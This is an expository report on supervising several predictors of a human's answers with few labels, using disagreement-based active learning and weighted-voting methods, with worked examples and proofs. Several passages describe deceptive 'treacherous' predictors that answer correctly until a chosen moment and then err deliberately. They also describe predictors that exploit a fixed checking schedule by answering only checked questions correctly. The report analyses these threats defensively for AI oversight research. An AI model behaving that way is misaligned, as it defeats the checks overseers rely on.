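# Asking humans only where predictors disagree: label savings and guarantees, with honest and with adversarial predictors

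## Many questions, few human answers

Disagreement-based querying is a family of methods for supervising several prediction models with few human answers. An overseer, the person or organisation responsible for a system's output, has several models that each predict how one particular human would answer a question. When the models agree, the overseer uses their answer without asking the human. If they disagree on a yes/no question, some of them must be wrong, so the overseer can ask the human and then discard or down-weight the models that were wrong.

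The mathematics comes from two older fields. Active learning studies algorithms that choose which examples a human should label. Prediction with expert advice studies how to combine forecasts from sources of unknown quality. Writers on AI safety became interested in both because they want AI systems to answer as a human overseer would, but the overseer's time is limited. Some of them also want the method to work even when a model deliberately answers questions wrong.

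### What a human answer costs

A label is the human's answer to a question. It is the standard for scoring the models, even if the human was tired or mistaken. Labels are cheap for simple material. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, 5,000 human labels cost 416 dollars, or about eight cents each. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, labelled 25,974 comments for 28 dollars, or roughly a tenth of a cent each.

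Skilled judgement can be expensive and slow. An expert oncologist can charge up to 500 dollars an hour for labelling, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some tasks take several hours. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, specialists needed more than an hour on average to grade each comparison between pieces of work. Even routine annotation can be slow. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites a report that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording.

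Human supervision is limited by speed as well as money, since an AI agent may act faster than anyone can review its work (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). The problem of making limited human supervision go further is called "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research. More is known about short questions with definite answers, and some of the relevant theory is nearly thirty years old. That theory fits the situation that *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* asks researchers to plan for, in which people can still produce a few labels but find it hard and expensive.

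The choice of question can greatly affect how often the system fails. In *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*, a system answers 100,000 questions a day and a human has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. With the numbers in that post, picking the human's question at random leads to 1,000,000 bad days. Suppose the system keeps an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, and the good ones hold at least a thousandth of the weight. Then asking the human the most contentious question each day leads to at most 1,000 bad days.

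### Several predictors of one human

A predictor is a model or fixed rule that answers every question. One way to make a predictor is to train a small language model on a few human labels and let it label the rest, as in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), where the labels record which of two responses a person prefers. An overseer could train several such models on different data, or buy them from different developers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement among language models to direct scarce expert effort, but its experts revise the written labelling instructions rather than score the models.

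The version that matters most for AI safety appears in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The overseer has n predictors of a human's answers. One is good, the others may be "arbitrarily evil", and the overseer does not know which one is good.

Learning theorists usually call any predictor an "expert", even an unskilled one such as the rule "always answer yes". *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) instead uses "expert" for the party that supplies the labels. This report calls the models "predictors" and the source of the labels "the human".

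The example from here on has 100 predictors and a stream of 10,000 yes/no questions. Each question is whether the same senior engineer would approve a proposed change to a piece of software. If every answer took her an hour and her time cost as much as the oncologist's, labelling the whole stream would cost 5 million dollars.

### The protocol

Each round runs as follows.

1. A question arrives.
2. Every predictor gives its answer, and the overseer sees all the answers.
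3. The overseer either answers from the predictions or queries, which means asking the human for the label.
4. If the overseer queries, the human supplies the label and the overseer's count of labels goes up by one.
5. The overseer uses a purchased label to discard or down-weight the predictors that were wrong. Without a label, every predictor keeps its standing.

These steps describe a stream of questions, where the overseer must deal with each one before seeing the next. Much of active learning works from a pool instead. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) gives the example of classifying web pages as news or not. A crawler quickly collects millions of pages, and the algorithm can look through all of them before choosing which one a human should read next.

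The overseer can search a pool for the most informative question, but can't do this with a stream. With a pool, success usually means having an accurate classifier at the end, and errors made while learning don't count. In a stream, each answer has consequences when the overseer gives it, even if the overseer requested no label for it. The two can also be combined, with the 100,000 questions of a single day forming a pool and the days forming a stream.

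It also matters whether the label comes before or after the answer. In the scheme for good and bad predictors, the overseer queries before answering and passes on the human's reply as its own answer. The learner in *Disagreement-Based Active Learning in Online Settings* (Huang, Salgia and Zhao, 2022) similarly either queries or predicts at each step. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023), the forecaster commits to an answer before deciding whether to see the label, so the label can improve only later answers. Querying first means waiting for the human, which is usually possible for a software change but often not for a reply in a live conversation.

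Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, keep separate counts for the two arrangements. Their "total error" is the number of rounds in which the algorithm's own prediction was wrong. Their "mistakes" leave out the rounds in which it also bought the label, because it could have waited for the human before acting. It follows that

$$\text{mistakes} \le \text{total error} \le \text{mistakes} + \text{labels}.$$

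An overseer with 20 mistakes and 50 labels therefore has a total error between 20 and 70. Below, a mistake means a wrong answer that the overseer gives out. If the overseer gets labels only after answering, every wrong prediction is a mistake.

### Counting mistakes and labels

A raw count of mistakes says little about a method, because the questions may be hard or the predictors poor. Learning theorists therefore compare the overseer with the best single predictor, which they identify with hindsight. If $L_n$ is the overseer's number of mistakes after $n$ questions and $L_{i,n}$ is the number that predictor $i$ would have made, the regret is

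$$R_n = L_n - \min_i L_{i,n}.$$

If the overseer in the running example makes 430 mistakes over the 10,000 questions and the best of the 100 predictors makes 400, the regret is 30. The overseer cannot calculate the regret during the run, because mistakes count on every question and it sees labels only for the questions it asks a human to label. However, a theorem can bound the regret in advance.

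Label complexity is the number of labels a method requests to reach a stated guarantee. The guarantee is typically an error rate below some target for a pool, and a bound on mistakes or regret for a stream. Label complexity is meaningful only alongside its guarantee, since an overseer who never asks anything has a label complexity of zero.

The usual goal in online learning is regret that grows more slowly than the number of questions, so that the average regret per question goes to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that pursuing this goal means assuming that every mistake is recoverable. They define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and they multiply the payoffs, whereas the standard theory adds them. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe per question looks small as an average, but over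 10,000 questions it leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The guarantees also depend on how good the best predictor is. In the realizable case, at least one predictor is never wrong. The last term in the formula is then zero, so regret equals the overseer's number of mistakes. In the agnostic case, even the best predictor may make mistakes, possibly often.

Most of the clean arguments hold only in the realizable case, where some predictor matches every human answer, and most real applications probably fall outside it. In *GDPval*, human experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with them on 66%. No predictor can match every answer from a panel whose members contradict each other. A single engineer is easier to match, but she too may judge the same change differently on different days.

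### Random questions, arbitrary questions and deliberate errors

Two further assumptions are about the questions, and a third is about the predictors. People discussing AI safety tend to conflate the three under the word "adversarial".

In the stochastic setting, each question-label pair is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so past questions are representative of future ones. If a predictor that looks only at the question was wrong on 3% of the first thousand questions, it will probably be wrong on about 3% of the next thousand.

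An adversarial sequence comes with no such promise. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) makes no assumption about how the sequence arises, and its bounds hold even for the worst one. This matters even when nobody is hostile. If the company in the running example starts a new product, the stream may fill with software changes unlike any the engineer has judged before, and old error rates may no longer apply. Plaut and colleagues also study an intermediate, "smoothed" setting, in which an adversary picks the distribution of each question but cannot concentrate it too heavily on a few questions.

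Predictors can err deliberately with either kind of question. *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control* assumes that questions are drawn at random from an unchanging distribution, but it requires a solution that works even when the predictor's errors are adversarial. A treacherous predictor answers correctly until a moment it chooses and then errs on purpose, so it can get the first thousand questions right and the next one wrong. Drawing questions at random does not protect against this, because the predictor's behaviour depends on more than the current question.

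Even a predictor that never changes its rule can do harm with a few wrong answers. *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a bad hypothesis that differs from the good one only in a very small number of strategically chosen situations. One wrong answer in 10,000 adds very little regret, but it might be the answer that allows a dangerous change.

Castro and colleagues let the environment choose the predictions as well as the labels, and their mistake bounds hold regardless of why a predictor erred. Results of this kind therefore also cover deliberate errors, although the analysis needs extra care when a predictor reacts to the overseer's random choices. A theorem that relies on past error rates carrying over to the future does not cover deliberate errors.

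### Three rounds by hand

A smaller example has four predictors, A to D, instead of 100. It assumes the realizable case, in which one predictor is never wrong, though the overseer does not know which. The overseer queries before answering and keeps a version space, the set of predictors that no label has yet contradicted.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Version space before the round | What the overseer does |
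|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | A, B, C, D | answers yes without a label |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | A, B, C, D | queries; the engineer's answer is yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | A, C | answers no without a label |

In round 1, all four predictors predict yes. One of them is never wrong, so the engineer's answer must be yes, and the overseer would learn nothing by asking her.

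In round 2 the predictors disagree, and the overseer can't tell which side includes the perfect one. The question is in the region of disagreement, the set of questions on which at least two surviving predictors give different answers. The overseer asks the engineer for the label, gives the engineer's "yes" as its answer, and drops B and D. If it had been required to answer before seeing the label, it could only have guessed at random.

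The four predictors also disagree in round 3, but the only dissenter is B, which the overseer has already dropped. A and C agree, and one of them is the perfect predictor, so the answer is no. The same four predictions would have required a label in round 1. After three questions, the overseer has requested one label and made no mistakes.

The rule is the same with 100 predictors, but the number that each label removes varies widely. If all 100 remain and split evenly, one label removes 50. If one predictor disagrees with the other 99 and the engineer sides with the 99, the label removes only one.

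All of this depends on having a perfect predictor. Without one, the engineer might have rejected the change in round 1, and the overseer would have given a wrong answer even though the predictors agreed. In round 2, the overseer may have permanently discarded B for the only error it would make in the whole stream. Methods for the agnostic case therefore tend to reduce a predictor's influence gradually. Hedge, for example, shrinks a predictor's weight with each recorded error.

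## Elimination by disagreement when questions are drawn at random

The overseer in the four-predictor example followed an algorithm that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994, known as CAL after their initials. CAL assumes the realizable case. The overseer asks for a label only when predictors in the version space disagree, and then deletes every predictor that the label contradicts.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes the principle as never requesting a label that the overseer could deduce from what it already knows. When all the surviving predictors agree, their answer must be correct because the perfect predictor is among them, so requesting the label would eliminate none of them. An overseer who skips these labels therefore has the same version space after every question as one who requests every label. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based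 Active Learning* (2014) builds its analysis of CAL on this property.

Choosing questions by disagreement goes back to query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. Their method draws two predictors at random from the version space and asks for a label only if they differ. If one predictor in a hundred disagrees with the rest, query by committee asks for a label only about 2% of the time, whereas CAL always asks because a single disagreeing predictor is enough. In 1997 Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby proved that, for certain linear classifiers, the error of query by committee falls exponentially with the number of labels. Their proof assumes that the correct rule is drawn at random from a known distribution, an assumption CAL does not need.

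### Finding a cut-off

The standard example for counting the labels CAL requests uses a threshold. Suppose a tool gives every software change a risk score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The engineer approves every change that scores below 0.6 and rejects the rest. The overseer doesn't know her threshold, so it starts with one predictor for every possible threshold.

| Question | Risk score | Surviving cut-offs before the question | What the overseer does |
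|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 to 1 | queries; the engineer approves |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 to 1 | queries; the engineer rejects |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 to 0.80 | approves without a label |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.80 | queries; the engineer rejects |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.70 | rejects without a label |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.70 | queries; the engineer approves |

After six questions the surviving cut-offs lie between 0.55 and 0.70. About 15% of new changes will score in that range, so the overseer can answer about 85% of questions without the engineer.

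A short argument gives the number of labels over a longer stream. Suppose m questions have arrived. The latest one needed a label only if it is now the closest to the cut-off on its own side, because otherwise an earlier label had already settled it. At most two of the m scores can be closest, one on each side. The questions come in random order, so each of the m was equally likely to come last, and the chance that the latest one needed a label is at most 2/m. Adding these chances over M questions gives

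$$\text{expected labels} \;\le\; 1 + \sum_{m=2}^{M} \frac{2}{m} \;\approx\; 2\ln M + 0.15.$$

For 10,000 questions that is fewer than 19 labels, and for a million questions fewer than 28.

Passive learning, in which the overseer buys a label for every question in a random sample, costs far more than CAL. To ensure that every surviving cut-off is wrong on at most 0.1% of future changes, the overseer needs a labelled score within 0.001 of the true cut-off on each side. About 3,700 random questions provide both scores with 95% probability. Passive learning requires labels for all 3,700. With CAL, the overseer draws the same questions and ends with the same surviving cut-offs, but buys fewer than 17 labels on average. At the oncologist's rate of 500 dollars a label, passive learning would cost 1.85 million dollars and CAL about 8,500 dollars.

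The gap widens as the target error ε shrinks. Halving ε doubles the number of random questions the overseer must see, which doubles the passive learner's labels but adds only about 1.4 labels to CAL's total. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that learning a threshold takes on the order of 1/ε labels passively and log(1/ε) labels with active binary search.

Binary search needs even fewer labels than CAL. With all 3,700 scores in a pool, the overseer could sort them, ask about the middle one and discard half the pool each time, which takes 12 labels. CAL asks about disputed questions in the order they arrive, whether or not they split the surviving predictors evenly, but the number of labels it needs still grows only logarithmically.

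### How far the disagreement spreads

Thresholds are an easy case because two nearly equal cut-offs disagree only on the narrow band of scores between them. In other sets of predictors, almost every question may produce some disagreement even though each predictor is nearly perfect, because each one errs on different questions.

The disagreement coefficient θ, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures this spread. Let h* be the best predictor. For any fraction r, let B(h*, r) be the set of predictors that differ from h* on at most a fraction r of the questions. Let DIS of that set be its region of disagreement. The definition, as in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026), is

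$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr\left[x \in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\right]}{r}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the predictors within r of the best disagree on a random question. Dividing by r compares this chance with the largest error any one of them can have.

With the engineer's cut-off at 0.6 and r = 0.01, the cut-offs within 1% of the truth run from 0.59 to 0.61. They disagree only about scores in that range, which covers 2% of the questions, so the ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2. Any smaller r gives the same ratio and no larger r gives a higher one, so θ = 2.

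Now suppose the engineer rejects changes only in a narrow band of scores, and the overseer has a predictor for every possible band. If the true band has width 0.01, the rule "approve everything" is wrong on only 1% of questions, and a rule that rejects only a vanishingly narrow band elsewhere is wrong on barely more. That narrow band could be anywhere, so the nearly correct rules together dispute practically every question, and θ is about 100. At the start of the stream, every question needs a label, because any new question could be the first rejection. Finding one rejected change takes about 100 labels on average. After that, the overseer only has to locate the two edges of the band, and each edge takes as few labels as a threshold.

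In the limit where the engineer approves everything, this first phase never ends and θ grows like 1/ε. This fits a 2005 result by Dasgupta, cited in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014), that in the worst case, active learning of such interval rules needs essentially as many labels as passive learning.

A finite set of predictors can have the same problem. Suppose one of 100 predictors is perfect, and each of the other 99 is wrong on its own separate 1% of the questions. Every predictor is at least 99% accurate, but they disagree on 99% of the questions, so θ = 99. Each label on a disputed question eliminates exactly one predictor. The largest possible θ for N predictors is N − 1, because each flawed predictor can add at most its own errors to the disputed questions.

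Hanneke and Yang connect these examples through the star number, which is the largest number of questions for which some predictor has, for each question, a rival that disagrees with it on that question and agrees with it on all the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. It equals the largest θ over all distributions of questions and all targets, and Hanneke and Yang show that almost all the other measures of difficulty in the active-learning literature have the same worst case.

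A large θ does not prove that a particular problem is hard. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the lower bounds that justify θ concern the worst problem with a given θ. A better choice of questions may still save labels on an easier problem with the same θ.

### The label bound without noise

The size of the set of predictors matters as well as the spread of their disagreements. For an infinite set, learning theorists measure size by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d. This is the largest number of questions for which the set contains a predictor for every possible pattern of yes/no answers. Thresholds have d = 1 because they can answer one question either way but can never reject the lower of two scores and approve the higher. Intervals have d = 2. A set of 100 predictors has d of at most 6,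 since seven questions have 128 possible answer patterns.

In the realizable case, CAL reaches error ε with a number of labels of order

$$\theta \cdot d \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon),$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. The proof is easiest to follow with the labels divided into rounds, as in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024). Let Δ be the probability of the region of disagreement at the start of a round.

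1. The questions that CAL asks during the round are random draws from the region of disagreement.
2. By the standard theory of passive learning, about θ·d such labels (again with a logarithmic factor) are enough to delete every predictor that is wrong on more than 1/(2θ) of the region.
3. The survivors are never wrong outside the region. Their error over all questions is therefore at most Δ/(2θ).
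4. By the definition of θ, predictors that close to the truth can disagree on at most θ × Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2 of the questions.

Each round at least halves the probability of the region of disagreement. After log₂(1/ε) rounds, that probability is below ε, and so is the error of every remaining predictor.

With a million predictors, θ = 2 and a target error of 0.1%, ten rounds are enough. In each round the overseer must delete every predictor that is wrong on more than a quarter of the region. The chance that one such predictor survives k labels is at most 0.75 to the power k, so 67 labels leave less than a 0.5% chance that any of the million survives. Ten rounds therefore take 670 labels and reach the target error with at least 95% confidence. Passive learning needs about 16,800 labels for the same guarantee. If θ were 100, the same calculation would give about 38,000 labels, and the bound would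 not guarantee any saving over passive learning. CAL would still request at most one label per question, so it can't use more labels than a passive learner that sees the same questions.

With only 100 predictors, the bound is less useful than simple counting. Each query eliminates at least one predictor and never the perfect one, so CAL can request at most 99 labels. The theory of θ is valuable when the set of predictors is huge, for example when it contains every setting of a model's parameters.

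### One contradiction is no longer enough

Everything so far assumes that some predictor never errs. Suppose instead that the best predictor has error rate ν = 0.05, because the engineer is inconsistent or because no predictor captures her judgement. The chance that it survives 100 random labels under CAL is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. CAL will almost certainly delete the best predictor, and may delete every predictor.

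*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) solved this problem with an algorithm called A², for "agnostic active". A² still draws its questions from the region of disagreement, but it deletes a predictor only when the evidence shows that another is better. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each remaining predictor's error rate, and deletes a predictor when its lower bound is above another's upper bound.

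Suppose the overseer has 200 labels from the region of disagreement. Predictor A was wrong on 10% of them, B on 15% and C on 30%. Ordinary 95% intervals are 6% to 14% for A, 10% to 20% for B and 24% to 36% for C. The overseer can delete C but must keep B, since A and B might be equally good. With many predictors the intervals have to be wider, because they must all be correct at once. The meaning of ε also changes, to the error above ν, so if ν is 0.05, an ε of 0.01 requires a predictor that is wrong on at most 6% of questions.

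A² needs an explicit record of which predictors survive, which is impractical for a large set. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni introduced a method in 2007 that avoids keeping this record. For each new question, it trains two predictors on the data so far, forcing one to answer yes to the new question and the other to answer no. If one forced answer leads to a much worse fit, the overseer infers that the other answer is right and records it as though it were a label. The overseer requests a label only if the two fits are close. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits this method with setting a new standard of simplicity for agnostic active learning.

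Importance weighting removes the need for a version space. The overseer queries each question with some probability p and counts the resulting label 1/p times, so a label it had a one in ten chance of requesting counts as ten. On average this cancels the effect of choosing the questions, which makes the weighted error of any predictor an unbiased estimate of its true error. According to *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), this holds even for predictors outside the set that the overseer used to choose its questions. No predictor is permanently eliminated, but a label with a very small p gets a very large weight, which makes the estimates erratic.

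### What noise costs

Suppose two predictors agree on 90% of the questions and differ on the other 10%, where the engineer sides with the first 55% of the time and with the second 45% of the time. If both match her everywhere else, their error rates are 4.5% and 5.5%. Because the split on disputed questions is close to even, picking the better predictor with 95% confidence takes about 270 labels on those questions. A passive learner samples from all the questions and needs about 2,700 labels, since nine out of ten fall where the predictors agree and don't help choose between them.

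The general rates follow the same pattern. To find a predictor within ε of the best, a passive learner needs a number of labels that grows as dν/ε², plus a term of order d/ε. This rate comes from the known limits of passive learning when ν is small, the regime that Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, study. For disagreement-based active learning, the standard upper bound is of order

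$$\theta \cdot d \left(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) states it in this form and takes it from Hanneke's 2014 survey. With ν = 0, only the realizable bound remains.

At ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the active learning term in the old bound, θν²/ε², is 25θ, and the passive term, ν/ε², is 500. Both omit constants, so they are not label counts, but their ratio shows how much an overseer might save. Thresholds have θ = 2, so the active term is 50. At θ = 20, it is 500 and active learning has no advantage. In the example with 99 separate flaws, θ is 99 and the active term is 2,475. The old bound therefore guarantees a saving only if θ is smaller than 1/ν, which is 20 here.

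No choice of questions can remove the dependence on ν²/ε². Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that under arbitrary noise an active learner needs a number of labels that grows as 1/ε², and *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) starts from this result. Later work refined the lower bound to order dν²/ε². The labels are needed because, as in the example with two predictors, an opponent who controls the noise can put all of it on the disputed questions, which makes every useful label close to a coin toss. For a fixed ν, halving ε quadruples the number of labels. Logarithmic dependence on 1/ε can return if the learner may decline to answer some questions and each refusal counts as a loss slightly below the average loss from guessing.

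The pattern of the noise may matter more than the amount. If the engineer gives an unusual answer 5% of the time on every question, and one predictor always matches her usual answer, a label on any disputed question is still right 95% of the time. Each round of elimination needs somewhat more labels than it would without noise, but the number of labels still grows only with log(1/ε). Learning theorists call this bounded, or Massart, noise. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a weaker condition, probably closer to real human judgement, in which the answers to some questions may be almost coin tosses as long as such questions are rare. Hanneke and Yang showed in 2014 that under this condition the best active learner always needs fewer labels than a passive one when the VC dimension is finite and ε is small enough. Whether this was also true of arbitrary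 noise remained open for another decade.

### Removing θ from the leading term

Hanneke (2025) answered yes in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*. Earlier general bounds multiplied the leading term by θ or a similar quantity. Hanneke's algorithm removes that factor, leaving a leading term of order dν²/ε², which matches the lower bound. For every set of predictors with finite VC dimension, this term is smaller than the passive term by a factor proportional to ν. At ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, leaving out the factor d, the new active term is 25 and the passive term is 500, even for sets whose old active term was in the thousands.

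The algorithm still uses disagreement, but it looks for large disagreements between predictors with the same error rate. Suppose two such predictors differ on 10% of the questions. Exactly one of them matches the engineer on each disputed question, so each predictor must be right on about half of those questions. Choosing between the two in that part of the question space therefore takes many labels. The algorithm isolates such regions and treats them separately while it gradually prunes the set of predictors.

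Hanneke and colleagues adapt the same idea to passive learning, and their version shows the steps in detail.

1. Estimate the error rates of the surviving predictors within the current region, and drop those that are clearly worse than the best.
2. Look for pairs of survivors whose error rates are close but whose answers differ on many questions.
3. Move the questions on which such a pair differs into a separate, noisier region.
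4. On the questions left behind, survivors with similar error rates must now give mostly similar answers, so a modest number of labels can find a good one.
5. Repeat inside the noisier region with a more tolerant definition of "differ on many questions".

A simple calculation suggests why θ can drop out. Wherever two predictors differ, one of them is wrong, so two predictors with error rates near ν can differ on at most about 2ν of the questions, or 10% when ν = 0.05. The region of disagreement of the whole version space can be about θ times larger than ν, because it collects the separate errors of many predictors. The older methods sampled from all of it, including the many questions on which only one weak predictor disagrees with the rest. Using labels only on questions where good predictors differ avoids most of that extra labeling. The proof has to handle many pairs at once, which this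 calculation does not.

Sets such as intervals remain hard. The realizable case is the agnostic case with ν = 0, where the leading term is zero, yet some interval problems still need about 1/ε labels. The lower-order terms must therefore account for these labels on the hard sets. They can also dominate when the best predictor is very good. At ν = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the leading term is 0.01 per unit of d, so nearly all the labels come from the lower-order terms. An overseer with excellent predictors, each with a different rare flaw, is in this position and gains little from the new theorem.

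### Where the proof needs random questions

As long as one predictor is perfect, CAL's answers are right for any sequence of questions. The proof assumes random questions only to bound the number of labels.

For thresholds, the argument fails at the claim that each of the m questions was equally likely to come last. Suppose the 10,000 changes arrive in order of decreasing risk, from a score just below 1 down to a score just above 0.6. After each rejection, the surviving cut-offs run from 0 up to the latest score. The next score is slightly lower and falls inside that range, so the overseer has to query again. Each label eliminates only a small part of the range, and the engineer ends up labeling all 10,000 changes. In random order, fewer than 19 labels would have been enough on average. A project whose changes slowly become safer would produce the same sequence without anyone intending it.

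When questions aren't drawn at random, the general proof fails at step 2, which says that a predictor that has matched every label in a round is probably right on most of the questions still to come. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) gives a version of this step for a variant of CAL, as an upper bound on the probability that the next question is disputed and a given survivor is wrong about it. The bound shrinks as the overseer sees more questions, but only because past and future questions come from the same distribution. When they don't, a survivor with a perfect record can be wrong on the next question and on every later one until a label eliminates it. The definition of θ also loses its meaning, because θ measures the region of disagreement by the probability that a random question falls in it.

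An overseer that has all the questions in advance can repair the step by shuffling them. This works if every predictor applies a fixed rule to each question, but not against a treacherous predictor, whose errors depend on the round as well as the question.

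## Weighted voting under a fixed label budget

Prediction with expert advice needs no shuffling, because its regret bounds hold for every sequence of questions, predictions and labels, even when a predictor's errors depend on the round. The basic version has no label budget. The overseer sees the label after answering each question, so only mistakes count.

### Halving

In the realizable case, where at least one predictor is always right, the overseer can take a majority vote among the predictors that have not yet been wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, the label eliminates at least half of the remaining predictors. Starting from 100, successive mistakes leave at most 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and then 1, which must be perfect. With N predictors, the overseer makes at most log₂ N mistakes, whatever the order of the questions. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) traces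 this "halving algorithm" to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in 1972.

CAL had to request a label for every change in the stream of steadily falling risk scores. With 10,000 candidate cut-offs, one of them perfect, halving makes at most 13 mistakes on that stream or any other. A bad order can therefore require many labels without causing many mistakes.

The limit is close to the best possible. Castro and colleagues note that an opponent reaches it by splitting the remaining predictors almost evenly each time and choosing the minority's prediction as the correct label.

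Like CAL, halving breaks down when no predictor is perfect, because it eventually deletes them all.

### Smaller weights instead of deletion

Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm keeps every predictor. Each starts with weight 1, and the overseer gives the answer with more total weight. When that answer is wrong, the overseer multiplies the weight of every wrong predictor by a fixed β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 gives the halving algorithm.

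Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, bound the mistakes by following the total weight. At each mistake, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total shrinks to at most (1+β)/2 of what it was. After L mistakes the total is at most N((1+β)/2)^L. But the best predictor, with L* mistakes, still has weight at least β^{L*}, and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Taking logarithms gives

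$$L \le \frac{\log_2 N + L^* \log_2(1/\beta)}{\log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

In the running example, where the best of 100 predictors makes 400 mistakes, the overseer makes at most 979 mistakes with β = 1/2 and at most 911 with β = 0.9. As β approaches 1, the multiplier on L* falls towards 2 but never below it.

No deterministic rule can do better than that factor of two. Suppose the overseer has two predictors, "always approve" and "always reject". An opponent who knows the overseer's rule can work out each answer in advance and set the label to its opposite. The overseer is then wrong all n times, while one of the two predictors is wrong at most n/2 times.

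Littlestone and Warmuth's randomized version removes the factor. The overseer picks one predictor with probability proportional to its weight and gives that predictor's answer. The opponent may know all the weights but must fix the label before the draw. With a suitable β, the overseer's long-run error rate can come as close as desired to the best predictor's.

### Hedge and its proof

Hedge is this randomized vote with β written as e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. Kumar, Abernethy and Saligrama (2022), in *ActiveHedge*, credit it to Freund and Schapire (1995) and describe it as essentially the best possible algorithm for the problem. Let ℓ be 1 if predictor i was wrong in round t and 0 otherwise. The update is

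$$w_{i,t} = w_{i,t-1}\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_{i,t}}.$$

In round $t$, the overseer's chance of a mistake is $\hat\ell_t$, the share of the total weight behind the wrong answer. The sum of these chances over all rounds is $\hat L_n$, and the total weight after round $t$ is $W_t$, with $W_0 = N$. The proof bounds the final total weight, $W_n$, from below and above.

1. The final total is at least the weight of the best predictor, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Therefore $\ln(W_n/W_0) \ge -\eta L^* - \ln N$.
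2. In round t the total changes by the factor $W_t/W_{t-1} = \sum_i p_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}$, where $p_{i,t}$ is predictor i's share of the weight before the update.
3. That sum is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$ for a random quantity X between 0 and 1 whose mean is $\hat\ell_t$. A classical inequality of Hoeffding's says that the logarithm of such an average is at most $-\eta\hat\ell_t + \eta^2/8$.
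4. Adding up the n rounds gives $\ln(W_n/W_0) \le -\eta \hat L_n + n\eta^2/8$.
5. The lower bound from step 1 cannot exceed the upper bound from step 4. Rearranging and dividing by η gives

$$\hat L_n - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8}.$$

The first term comes from having to find the best predictor and falls as η grows, while the second comes from overreacting to individual errors and rises with η. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / n), where the bound becomes √((n/2) ln N).

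For 100 predictors and 10,000 questions, η is about 0.061, so each error reduces a predictor's weight by about 6%. The regret is at most 152, so an overseer whose best predictor makes 400 mistakes can expect to make at most 552. At the end of the stream, a predictor with 400 errors has about 430 times the weight of one with 500. An overseer who knew in advance that the best predictor would make only 400 mistakes could use a larger η, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound on the regret would then be about 65.

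### Buying labels by coin toss

So far the overseer has seen all 10,000 labels. Helmbold and Panizza proposed a variant in which the forecaster must request each label and can do so only rarely. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz determined how small the regret can be in that variant, up to a constant factor, in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (2005). Their version of Hedge, for a budget of m labels over n questions, works as follows.

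1. Answer the question with the usual weighted draw.
2. Toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability q = m/n.
3. On heads, buy the label and multiply the weight of each wrong predictor by $e^{-\eta/q}$. On tails, leave all the weights alone.

The overseer requests m labels on average. It tosses a coin to decide which questions to check, because a malicious predictor could exploit a fixed schedule. If the overseer checked every tenth question, such a predictor could answer those correctly, get the other nine wrong and never be caught. The overseer must toss the coin after the predictors have committed to their answers.

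Dividing by q is importance weighting again, now applied to each predictor's losses. The estimated loss of predictor i is ℓ/q if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its average is

$$q \cdot \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{q} + (1-q)\cdot 0 = \ell_{i,t}.$$

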